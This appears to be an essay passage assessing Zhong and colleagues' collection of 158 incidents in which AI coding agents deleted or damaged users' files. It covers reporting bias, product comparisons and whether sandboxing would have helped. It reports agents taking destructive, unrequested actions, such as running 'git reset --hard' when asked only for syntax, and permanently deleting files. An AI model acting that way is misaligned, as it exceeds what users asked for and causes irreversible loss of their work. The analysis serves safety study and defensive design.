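Zhong and colleagues' 158 incidents come from 26 months in which coding agents gained millions of users. Nobody knows how many sessions those users ran or how many losses they never reported, so we can't calculate a risk per session from these incidents. A company could estimate that risk by picking sessions at random from its logs and counting those in which files were lost or damaged.

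The counts aren't a sound basis for ranking products either. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and Cursor in 37, but most of the collection comes from GitHub issues, where Claude Code's users report many problems. Cursor's users often post on the company's own forum.

Dramatic losses are also more likely to become public. The AI Incident Database's *Gemini CLI* page lists a July 2025 case in which a product manager reported that Google's command-line agent had permanently deleted his files. Someone who recovers a file from Git in a minute has much less reason to write about it, so the 40% figure for permanent loss is probably too high for file damage in general. The 83% figure for people who noticed immediately may also be too high, because people can't report damage they haven't found.

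Many of the reports concern shell commands rather than new programs that a validator could test. In *I asked it a git question, it ran `git reset --hard origin/main`*, a user wanted only the right syntax for a colleague's Git problem. The agent supplied it, then ran a different command that discarded hours of work.

Zhong and colleagues classify the causes by the roles of the model, the harness and the user, not by whether code was waiting for a verdict, so their figures can't show how many losses a staged test loop would have prevented. The figures do allow a rough estimate of how many losses a private copy of the project could have affected. Leaked secrets account for 17% of the incidents and exploits, and harm to system files and users' other files for about 29%. Roughly half are therefore changes inside the project, where a private copy could have protected the originals, though the percentages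 exclude different sets of unknown cases.
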